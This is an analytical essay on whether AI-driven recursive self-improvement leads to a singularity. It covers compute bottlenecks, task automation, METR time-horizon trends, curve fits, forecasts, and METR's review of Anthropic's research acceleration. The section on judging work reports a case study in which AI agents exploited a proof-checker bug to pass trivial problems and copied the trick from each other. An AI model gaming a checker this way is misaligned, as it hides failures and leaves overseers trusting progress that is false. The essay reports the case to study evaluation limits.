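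If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, no matter how many AI researchers there are. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, to 512 times the starting level at σ = 0.9 and more than 500,000 times at σ = 0.95. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if σ is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

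Once effort stops rising, the growth rate falls, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu derive what an explosion requires when the stock of chips is fixed. In terms of the returns ratio r, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, just as in the model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r × (1−γ) must exceed 1.
- If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves.

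They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. When σ is 1, a cost-minimising company spends a share 1−γ of its research budget on labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. If the same share applied to research as a whole, r would have to exceed 3, which is higher than most of the estimates for software.

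Growth can speed up for a while even if σ is below 1. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.25, so r = 4, and suppose σ = 0.83 and γ = 0.5. If cognitive labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, the growth rate almost doubles while efficiency rises 243-fold, after which growth slows. If research didn't need experiments, the growth rate would have risen about 60-fold over the same range and continued rising towards a singularity.

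### What AI companies' choices reveal

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies responded as compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. The more easily compute can replace researchers, the more strongly companies should have shifted towards compute. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, they estimated a σ of 2.58. That would make compute and researchers good substitutes, so limited compute would not prevent an explosion.

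They then changed one assumption, counting experiments near the size of the latest models instead of raw compute, because useful experiments may have to get larger as AI models do. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements.

A made-up example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. A tenfold change in relative prices has produced a hundredfold change in the ratio of compute to researchers, so σ is 2. But if a full-size experiment now also uses 100 times as much compute, because the company's largest models have grown, then the company runs only as many of these experiments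 per researcher as before, and each costs ten times as much. The number of experiments per researcher has not changed despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

Some statistical evidence supports counting large experiments. Adding model size to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. However, the data for this version are worse, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure.

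The ratio of one third came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute, nine times as much as final training runs. Using a ratio that is wrong by the same factor every year would not bias σ, but treating the ratio as constant when it changed over the years would. The two estimates for 2024 differ so much that there is little reason to be confident the ratio was constant.

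The estimate of σ based on raw compute isn't robust either. With data from 2020 onwards, it falls to 1.49, less than one standard error above 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89. By their own conditions, that value would rule out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar to the others.

Both versions also rely on past changes in the mix of researchers and compute to predict what would happen if AI multiplied the research workforce by a thousand or a million. In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's findings inconclusive.

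### Can better software provide more experiments?

Proponents of a software explosion argue that the number of experiments can grow. Eth and Davidson point out in their Forethought report that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many useful experiments, both inputs double. Research effort then doubles whatever σ is, and an explosion again requires only that r exceed 1.

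How useful the extra experiments are depends on how much researchers learn from them about the next model. If a company uses better algorithms to build a more capable model on the same chips, a full-size experiment for that model takes as many chips as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that better algorithms do not increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run. A company could instead use the better algorithms to run more experiments at the old level of capability, but researchers might learn less about the new model from them.

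The truth could easily lie in between. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency yields only 41% more useful experiments, so that it takes two doublings of efficiency to double the number of experiments. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input. An explosion is then still possible, but r has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

Companies can also learn from experiments on models much smaller than the latest ones. If they could predict a large model's behaviour from one a thousandth of its size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But it would raise the ceiling on research effort a thousandfold, which could allow a great deal of progress. To remove the ceiling, AI systems would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

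The ratio of compute to researchers has already changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is low, i.e. that raw compute and labour are strong complements. It is a weaker reason if the relevant input is full-size experiments, because models also grew, which used up much of the additional compute.

### The tasks that remain

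Even with unlimited experiments, AI systems might be unable to do some of the cognitive work. The standard equation for ideas leaves out this problem because it adds up all researchers into one number. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

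Aghion, Jones and Jones instead divide work into many tasks that are complements. Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links because they limit the whole process. Suppose a research project consists of 100 one-day tasks that must be done in sequence. If AI makes 90 of them a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days instead of 100. The ten unautomated tasks then take up 92% of the time, up from 10%. Speeding up the other 90 even further would save less than one more day.

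As AI speeds up some research tasks, the tasks it cannot speed up account for a growing share of the cost of research. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that live music becomes relatively more expensive as other industries get more productive. A string quartet still takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did two centuries ago.

Growth can therefore stay moderate while AI takes over almost all research tasks. Suppose that research combines tasks in fixed proportions and that AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks every year. After ten years, people do only 0.1% of the tasks. But if people move to the tasks that are left, the number of people per remaining task doubles each year. This has the same effect as doubling the number of human researchers every year, which in Jones's equation leads to steady exponential growth.

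If extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, the need for people limits research less. The table shows how much research a fixed number of people could do with unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, compared with no AI. Tadepalli's central assumption is a σ of 0.61, which here applies between research tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum increase if σ = 0 | Maximum increase if σ = 0.61 |
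|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 134,000-fold |

If AI could never do the last 1% of tasks, research would have a permanent ceiling and the growth rate would eventually fall. But the ceiling might be so high that research would hit another limit first. Full automation removes the ceiling. With full automation and no bottleneck from experiments, r only has to exceed 1 for a singularity.

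### How fast automation must advance

Progress could accelerate before full automation if AI took over the remaining tasks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues, in their work on networks of technologies, use a model of task automation to study how much this speed matters. Tadepalli derives an explicit condition. When technology, A, improves by 1%, AI systems do η% more work per chip on automated tasks, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. An explosion requires that both of these ratios exceed 1:

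- Efficiency: λη/β
- Automation: λμ/((1−σ)β)

A high value of one ratio cannot make up for a low value of the other. If efficiency improves but automation lags, people become the bottleneck. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a fixed amount of AI labour has to be spread over more work.

In this model, humans still do some of the research at every finite level of technology, but a singularity is possible. The human share shrinks toward zero, and whether a singularity occurs depends on how fast it shrinks compared with how fast ideas get harder to find.

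Tadepalli estimates the automation ratio from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes in half its attempts. The horizon doubled about every 131 days from 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no task longer than it, and estimates how common longer tasks are from the 96 tasks in METR's test. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Tadepalli counts only 46% of the horizon's growth, because the rest came from more training compute.

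The central estimates are 3.45 for the automation ratio and 1.07 for the efficiency ratio. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs over plausible ranges, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency ratio is lower in 80% of the simulations, so unautomated tasks look like a smaller obstacle than the returns to software research. With the other central estimates unchanged, the automation ratio would still be about 1.35 if tasks could not substitute for each other at all.

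This result depends heavily on METR's tasks resembling AI research. METR chose them to test AI systems, so their mix of lengths may not match that of researchers' work. If long tasks are much more common in research, as at the low end of Tadepalli's range, and doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another, the automation ratio falls to about 0.5. A task's length may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A researcher may need only a few minutes to decide which of two projects is more promising, yet that might be harder for AI systems than a week of programming.

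Like other estimates of r, the efficiency ratio depends on the choice of research input. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. Using the 3.3-fold growth in AI chips instead would give a ratio of 0.77. Tadepalli also leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% doesn't reflect the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

### Laboratories and factories

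Genewein and colleagues expect even AI researchers that think at superhuman speed to spend time waiting for experiments. The wait may be short for experiments on a computer, but the speed of physical experiments depends on factors like how fast chemicals react and how quickly machines can move heavy objects. Simulations can replace some physical experiments, but Genewein and colleagues think simulations of new organisms or the weather cannot be precise enough over long periods.

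Most AI research happens on computers, so it may not need many physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis for why it might, which one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the abstraction barrier. AI systems learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones without interacting with the physical world. If so, AI would have to test new concepts against reality, and its intelligence might grow only as fast as experimental science advances.

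They illustrate this with a model trained only on scientific writing from before Isaac Newton, which they think is highly unlikely to work out general relativity. This is plausible, but Newton also had only earlier science to build on, and no single person got from that science to general relativity. The example therefore doesn't show whether the model would fail because it lacks physical experience or because it would have to repeat two centuries of work.

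If every round of improvement needs an experiment, a minimum duration for experiments prevents a singularity, as any other minimum generation time would. It doesn't necessarily cap the growth rate, because a company can run many experiments at once and learn more from each round. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last, so ten such experiments that each last a month would take ten months, however many laboratories there are.

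Proponents answer that better researchers would need fewer experiments. If AI systems chose experiments so well that they needed only ten instead of a thousand, research that has to run experiments one after another would become a hundred times faster. Better choices could then speed it up by at most another factor of ten, since it would still need at least one experiment.

Slow factories hold back the loops that depend on better chips, but they affect a software explosion mainly by delaying additional computing power. Companies can avoid part of that delay by reassigning chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by giving them priority over other work, or within weeks by installing new hardware. Reassigning chips can produce an increase that large only while research uses a small part of the company's chips. Once research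 uses more than half, reassigning the rest can't double the number of AI researchers.

### Judging work that surpasses the judge

Recursive self-improvement also requires a way to tell improvements from failures. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers. AI systems already outgrow tests faster and faster. Once they generally surpass people, researchers can no longer compare their answers with human ones, and people may be too slow to check the work.

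Good judgement becomes more important as the number of AI researchers grows. Suppose they propose a million changes to a training method, of which 1,000 are real improvements. A test that accepts all the real improvements and 1% of the other changes would let through about 10,000 useless changes, so only 9% of the accepted changes would be real improvements. A thousand times as many proposals of the same quality would bring a thousand times as many real improvements, but that share would still be 9%.

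The errors may also get worse as AI systems learn what the test rewards. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. If something similar happened in a self-improvement loop, measured progress could keep accelerating while real progress slowed or stopped.

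The same problem affects training data. AI companies may run out of good human-written text and need their models to produce more. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse, so someone has to select the good parts. In chess and Go, the rules determine who won, so the program AlphaZero could reach superhuman strength by playing against itself. Most other work has no rules that determine which output is good.

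How much the evaluation problem limits growth depends on who does the judging. If people must approve every important step, judging is an unautomated task and caps the speed of research like other weak links. If AI systems do the judging with some errors, progress may only slow down. A loop that improves only efficiency, which is easy to check, could continue even if nobody could tell whether AI systems were becoming more generally intelligent or were still safe.

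Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI create new tests, for instance by setting problems for other AI systems or competing against them. Competition stays difficult because the opponents improve too, but winning shows only that a system is better than its opponents at that particular game. They also suggest judging AI by its contribution to an open-ended goal, such as scientific progress. This is a broader test, but the feedback is rare and noisy. If scientists need a year to confirm a discovery, each round of improvement that depends on their confirmation takes at least a year, however fast the AI can think.

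## Do measured trends in AI point to a singularity?

The strength of the feedback in AI research is hard to measure directly, but researchers have tracked the resulting progress for years. The shape of the trend depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs, for example, improve linearly in Elo points but exponentially in their odds of winning. A true singularity remains one on a logarithmic scale, but other changes of scale can produce a singularity where there was none.

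### When a score becomes infinite

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "coordinate singularity" for a measure of AI that becomes infinite although nothing infinite has happened. The term comes from physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, some quantities became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates.

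Mean time between failures is such a measure. Suppose an AI system makes five errors per 100 hours of work, and its developers reduce that number by one each year. Its mean time between failures starts at 20 hours, rises to 25, 33, 50 and 100, and becomes infinite after five years. This is exactly the hyperbola with p = 2, even though the developers eliminated only one error per 100 hours each year.

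The best-known measure of AI progress, METR's time horizon, has a similar weakness. METR tests AI systems on mostly software tasks and fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is usually the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, but a stricter version uses 80%.

Ord points out that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could do tasks of this kind, however long, with perfect reliability. The system might still need far more data than a person to learn something new, and other systems might do much harder tasks with less computation. A horizon also measures duration rather than speed. Ord therefore doubts that a rising horizon would shorten rounds of AI research by much, which a true singularity requires.

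However, the horizon depends on more than how often a system makes mistakes. If mistakes came at a constant rate per hour, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 11. The model must therefore have failed at many fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length. It set a record on the 50% measure but was no better than some older models on the 80% measure.

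### METR's time horizons

On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. It reached three and a half hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

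According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, the old doubling time of seven months meant growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and the new one means about tenfold. METR's estimate depends on the starting date.

| Data used | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter when measured over periods that start later. It could be falling steadily, as it would before a singularity, but because these periods overlap, a single change of pace could produce the same pattern. If horizons grew slowly until some time in 2024 and quickly ever since, periods that start later would include less of the slow growth and give shorter doubling times. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months, so the doubling time has not clearly continued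 to fall.

The forum post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' spending on computation. This makes sense if reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold in a year while that spending is a small part of its budget, but not once it is half.

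### A step up in 2024

Epoch AI found a similar change in the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that METR's horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both dates roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Since then, the index has risen steadily. Epoch AI estimated the pace at about 15 points a year using data up to December 2025, and at 14 points a year using data up to September 2026. Because a point represents roughly a fixed percentage gain, this is exponential growth, at a higher rate than before 2024.

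The two series agree quite well. Naam cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Before the 90% acceleration, when the index rose by about 8 points a year, the horizon would have doubled every seven and a half months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures rely heavily on programming and cover many of the same models.

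Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests more systematically whether progress sped up once or keeps speeding up. It fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics score and WeirdML, a score for unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fits each curve to the early results, checks its predictions against the next six months of results, then adds one more result to the fit and repeats.

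On the first three measures, two straight lines predicted the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. On WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change there.

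This is good evidence of a step up but gives little support to a singularity. It doesn't exclude one, because several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI says it cannot pin down the growth rate. The test also leaves out an important candidate, since none of the eight curves is a hyperbola in the horizon itself. On a logarithmic scale, that curve bends upwards only gently until shortly before its singularity, and it is far less extreme than a hyperbola fitted to the logarithm of the horizon.

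Growth rates can also keep rising without any feedback, for example when a faster-growing company becomes a larger part of a total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds up the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026, which looks strongly super-exponential. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic's share grew, without either company having to speed up. If both kept their own pace, the combined rate would level off at about tenfold a year.

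### Fitting a date to METR's data

*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a forum post written soon after GPT-5 came out, tried to find the date on which the time horizon becomes infinite. Its formula makes the horizon proportional to

1 / (T − t)^q

where T is the date of the singularity and q sets the shape of the curve. This is the solution of the power law with p = 1 + 1/q. The simplest hyperbola has q = 1, and larger values of q give less abrupt curves.

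The post reported that even the simplest hyperbola had only a third of the squared error of an exponential. A reader, gjm, found that the comparison was unfair because the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the horizons. When gjm fitted both to the horizons, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. The author agreed and put a correction at the top of the post.

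The original results contained a clue. The fit kept improving as q rose, and a higher q makes the curve more like an exponential. The author stopped at q = 3 for two reasons unrelated to the fit. Such exponents are usually close to 1 in physics. Also, with a higher q, the horizon would reach one month well before it became infinite, but the author expected an AI system that could do month-long tasks to be close to doing tasks of any length.

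All of these curves pass through nearly the same horizon in August 2025, a little over two hours on the tasks METR used at the time, but their singularity dates are more than two years apart. The last column, calculated from those dates, shows how much the horizon would grow over the next six months on each curve.

| Curve | Exponent p | Horizon becomes infinite | Growth from August 2025 to February 2026 |
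|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 | infinite |
| q = 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 9.1-fold |
| q = 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 4.4-fold |
| q = 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 3.6-fold |
| q = 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 3.3-fold |
| gjm's exponential | 1 | never | 2.5-fold |

The first two curves failed. For the others, the result depends on which AI model is compared with GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon 3.4 to 4.2 times as long as GPT-5's, depending on how much a later correction by METR lowered GPT-5's value. That is longer than the exponential predicted and close to what the three remaining hyperbolas predicted. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in the same month, had a horizon only a little over half as long as that of Opus 4.6, shorter than even the exponential predicted. A somewhat faster exponential, with a doubling time of about three months, would also have predicted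 the result for Opus 4.6.

METR's measurement errors are larger than the differences between these curves. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the error range was over 20 hours, more than four times the estimate. METR attributed this to having too few long tasks, and The Decoder reports only 14 relevant samples.

### Why the date is so uncertain

On any of these curves, the time left until the singularity is q divided by the current growth rate. If the horizon is growing at 200% a year, each increase of 1 in q delays the singularity by half a year, which is why the dates in the table are about six months apart.

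The growth rate depends on differences between successive measurements, and q depends on how those differences change. Each step magnifies the measurement errors. Suppose three models released six months apart have true horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, so that growth is exactly exponential. If METR measured the middle one 20% too low and the others correctly, the horizon would seem to grow 1.6-fold in the first six months and 2.5-fold in the second. The growth rate would seem to have doubled within six months, and a hyperbola through the three points would put the singularity less than a year after the last model's release.

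More data would help, but the most informative part of a hyperbola is very short. A company that releases a model every three months would provide only about four data points in the last year before a singularity, and perhaps none in the last tenfold rise. On METR's tasks, those last points would lie above 16 hours, where the measurements are least reliable. METR would need much longer tasks to detect a real approach to a singularity.

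The choice of data matters even more in Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious attempt to calculate the moment of the singularity to the millisecond. Pedersen fits hyperbolas to five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model, on a logarithmic scale
- the time between major model releases
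- the share of code written by GitHub's Copilot
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in the past year.

When he fitted all five together, the best-fitting date for the singularity was always infinitely far away. A hyperbola whose singularity is very distant is almost a straight line over a few years, and straight lines fitted most of the data well. Any finite date from this method was the latest date he allowed the computer to try.

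Pedersen then looked for measures that a hyperbola with a nearby singularity fits better than a straight line does. The only one he found was the number of papers about emergence, for which the fitted singularity falls in 2034. He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerates. When a reader found mistakes in three of the MMLU scores, he corrected them, and the date didn't change.

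This does not rule out accelerating capabilities. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they could not approach infinity however much the models improved. The Copilot series has only two points, and a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers fits any two points perfectly. Exponentially falling prices give a straight line on a logarithmic scale. When Pedersen left out the papers, the date jumped to the edge of the search range, so it had depended on that one series, which does not measure AI.

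### The AI 2027 forecast

A forecast can also include a singularity as an assumption. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizon and gave substantial weight to a super-exponential option, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

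These doubling times add up to ten times the first one, so if the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. This is a power law with p = 1.15.

In a June 2025 critique of the model, the blogger titotal objected that, with this option, the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI systems are now. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach a working month, about 167 hours, if the next doubling takes four and a half months.

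| Horizon today | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 second | 86 months | 39 months |

Starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter delays the ordinary exponential forecast by more than four years but the super-exponential one by only 15 months. On the super-exponential curve, the early doublings take up most of the time before the singularity and the later ones almost none, so the forecast depends mainly on the current doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

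The curve also fits the past badly, as titotal pointed out. Traced back from a horizon of one hour in early 2025, it reaches GPT-2's horizon of two seconds in about 2017, roughly two years before GPT-2 came out.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model. But he defended the super-exponential option, which he had based on an argument about skills rather than a fitted curve. A person who can do a one-year project can usually do a two-year project with few more skills, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier than earlier ones. An AI system that matched people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and if such a system is possible, the horizon must become infinite at some finite level of capability.

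This is a good reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. It also makes the infinity a coordinate singularity, because an infinite horizon would only mean that the system was about as good as a person at planning and finishing long projects. The argument doesn't establish whether the right figure is 10% rather than 2% or 20%, or whether doublings start to get easier at one hour, one month or one year. So titotal's criticism of the numbers and Lifland's argument about skills can both be right.

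The forecast has so far matched benchmark results reasonably well. Naam reads *AI 2027* as predicting an 80% horizon of about 11 hours for July 2026. METR hasn't measured the latest models, but from their scores on Epoch AI's index, Naam estimates horizons of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. An ordinary exponential fits those values about equally well.

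### Acceleration at Anthropic

Public measures cover only the models that companies let outsiders test. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

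Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The central result, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

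This second acceleration adds to the one in 2024 and doesn't appear in Epoch AI's public index, partly because METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's estimates had already risen, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5. These estimates cover largely the same period with more models added each time, so the rise alone doesn't show that the pace increased from month to month.

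The size of the acceleration depends a lot on the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this last value may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further reservations. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster by comparison. And because the index consists of tasks with easily checked answers, it may exaggerate the improvement in other work.

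Even if the pace did double, two growth rates are compatible with almost any future. Progress may have sped up again and now continue as a steady exponential. The growth rate could keep doubling every year and eventually exceed any number, without a singularity. Or the two rates could lie on a hyperbola, where 1 divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero. The next table gives the date on which such a hyperbola would become infinite, treating each index point as a fixed percentage gain. METR made no such extrapolation.

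| Increase in pace | Basis | A hyperbola becomes infinite in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 2039 |
| 1.4-fold | models from all developers | 2029 |
| 1.9-fold | METR's central estimate | autumn 2027 |
| 2.8-fold | top of the confidence interval | early 2027 |

METR's results therefore support the claim that growth rates have risen, and the rates seem to have risen twice for at least one company. But the results provide almost no evidence about whether or when a singularity will occur.

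### How much of it is due to AI?

A feedback loop requires AI to cause the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very uncertain about this figure and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic had also attributed Mythos Preview's jump in capability to human research.

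If 80% is right, the pace of progress at Anthropic would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI's contribution, rather than 1.9 times. Progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Employees reported much larger effects in informal polls. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates little weight because employees made them with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

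METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. If this is correct, the pace could rise again. But METR's view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its latest view.

Nobody outside the two organisations can check most of this. METR says in a note at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the deletions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them as necessary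 to avoid giving other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as finding that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

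A factor of 1.97 is only just below 2, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as concluding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

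### Who does the research?

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude does by classifying tasks according to how independently Claude works on them. Claude helps make these ratings. Under human supervision, Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, reported by thezvi, has Claude leading most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

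This is the steepest of the measured trends and the least useful for detecting a singularity. A share cannot exceed 100%, and if this one had kept growing at the same rate after August, it would have passed 100% within three months. The index also measures who leads the work rather than how quickly it gets done. Handing a task from a researcher to Claude could double the pace of research or leave it unchanged.

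OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are much less impressive than the benchmark results. The 80% horizon on these tasks is about 15 minutes, while Naam derives a horizon of 4 hours, 16 times as long, for GPT-5.6 Sol from Epoch AI's index. Some gap was to be expected because the tasks differ, but Naam considers this one remarkable and concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI systems than benchmarks suggest.

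A constant gap would not affect the growth rate. If the horizon for real research were always a sixteenth of the benchmark horizon, both would double at the same rate. If they doubled every four months, the research horizon would be only 16 months behind. Naam's better evidence is that OpenAI's result for July was similar to the average for January to July, but the middle of that period was only three months before July. In three months, a 15-minute horizon that doubles every four months would grow to about 25 minutes, which is easy to miss in data that group tasks by rough length.

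## How much growth do physical limits leave room for?

Physics sets some limits on growth that research cannot remove, although measured trends do not show where growth will end. If the growth rate rises with AI capability, it can keep rising only while capability does. The number of times capability can double before reaching those limits therefore affects how fast progress can become.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

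In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer has to release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit of information:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

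Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) turns this into a limit for AI chips by estimating how many bits a chip must erase in one arithmetic operation. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in 2025 managed about 10^13, so the limit is about three million times higher, or between 21 and 22 doublings away.

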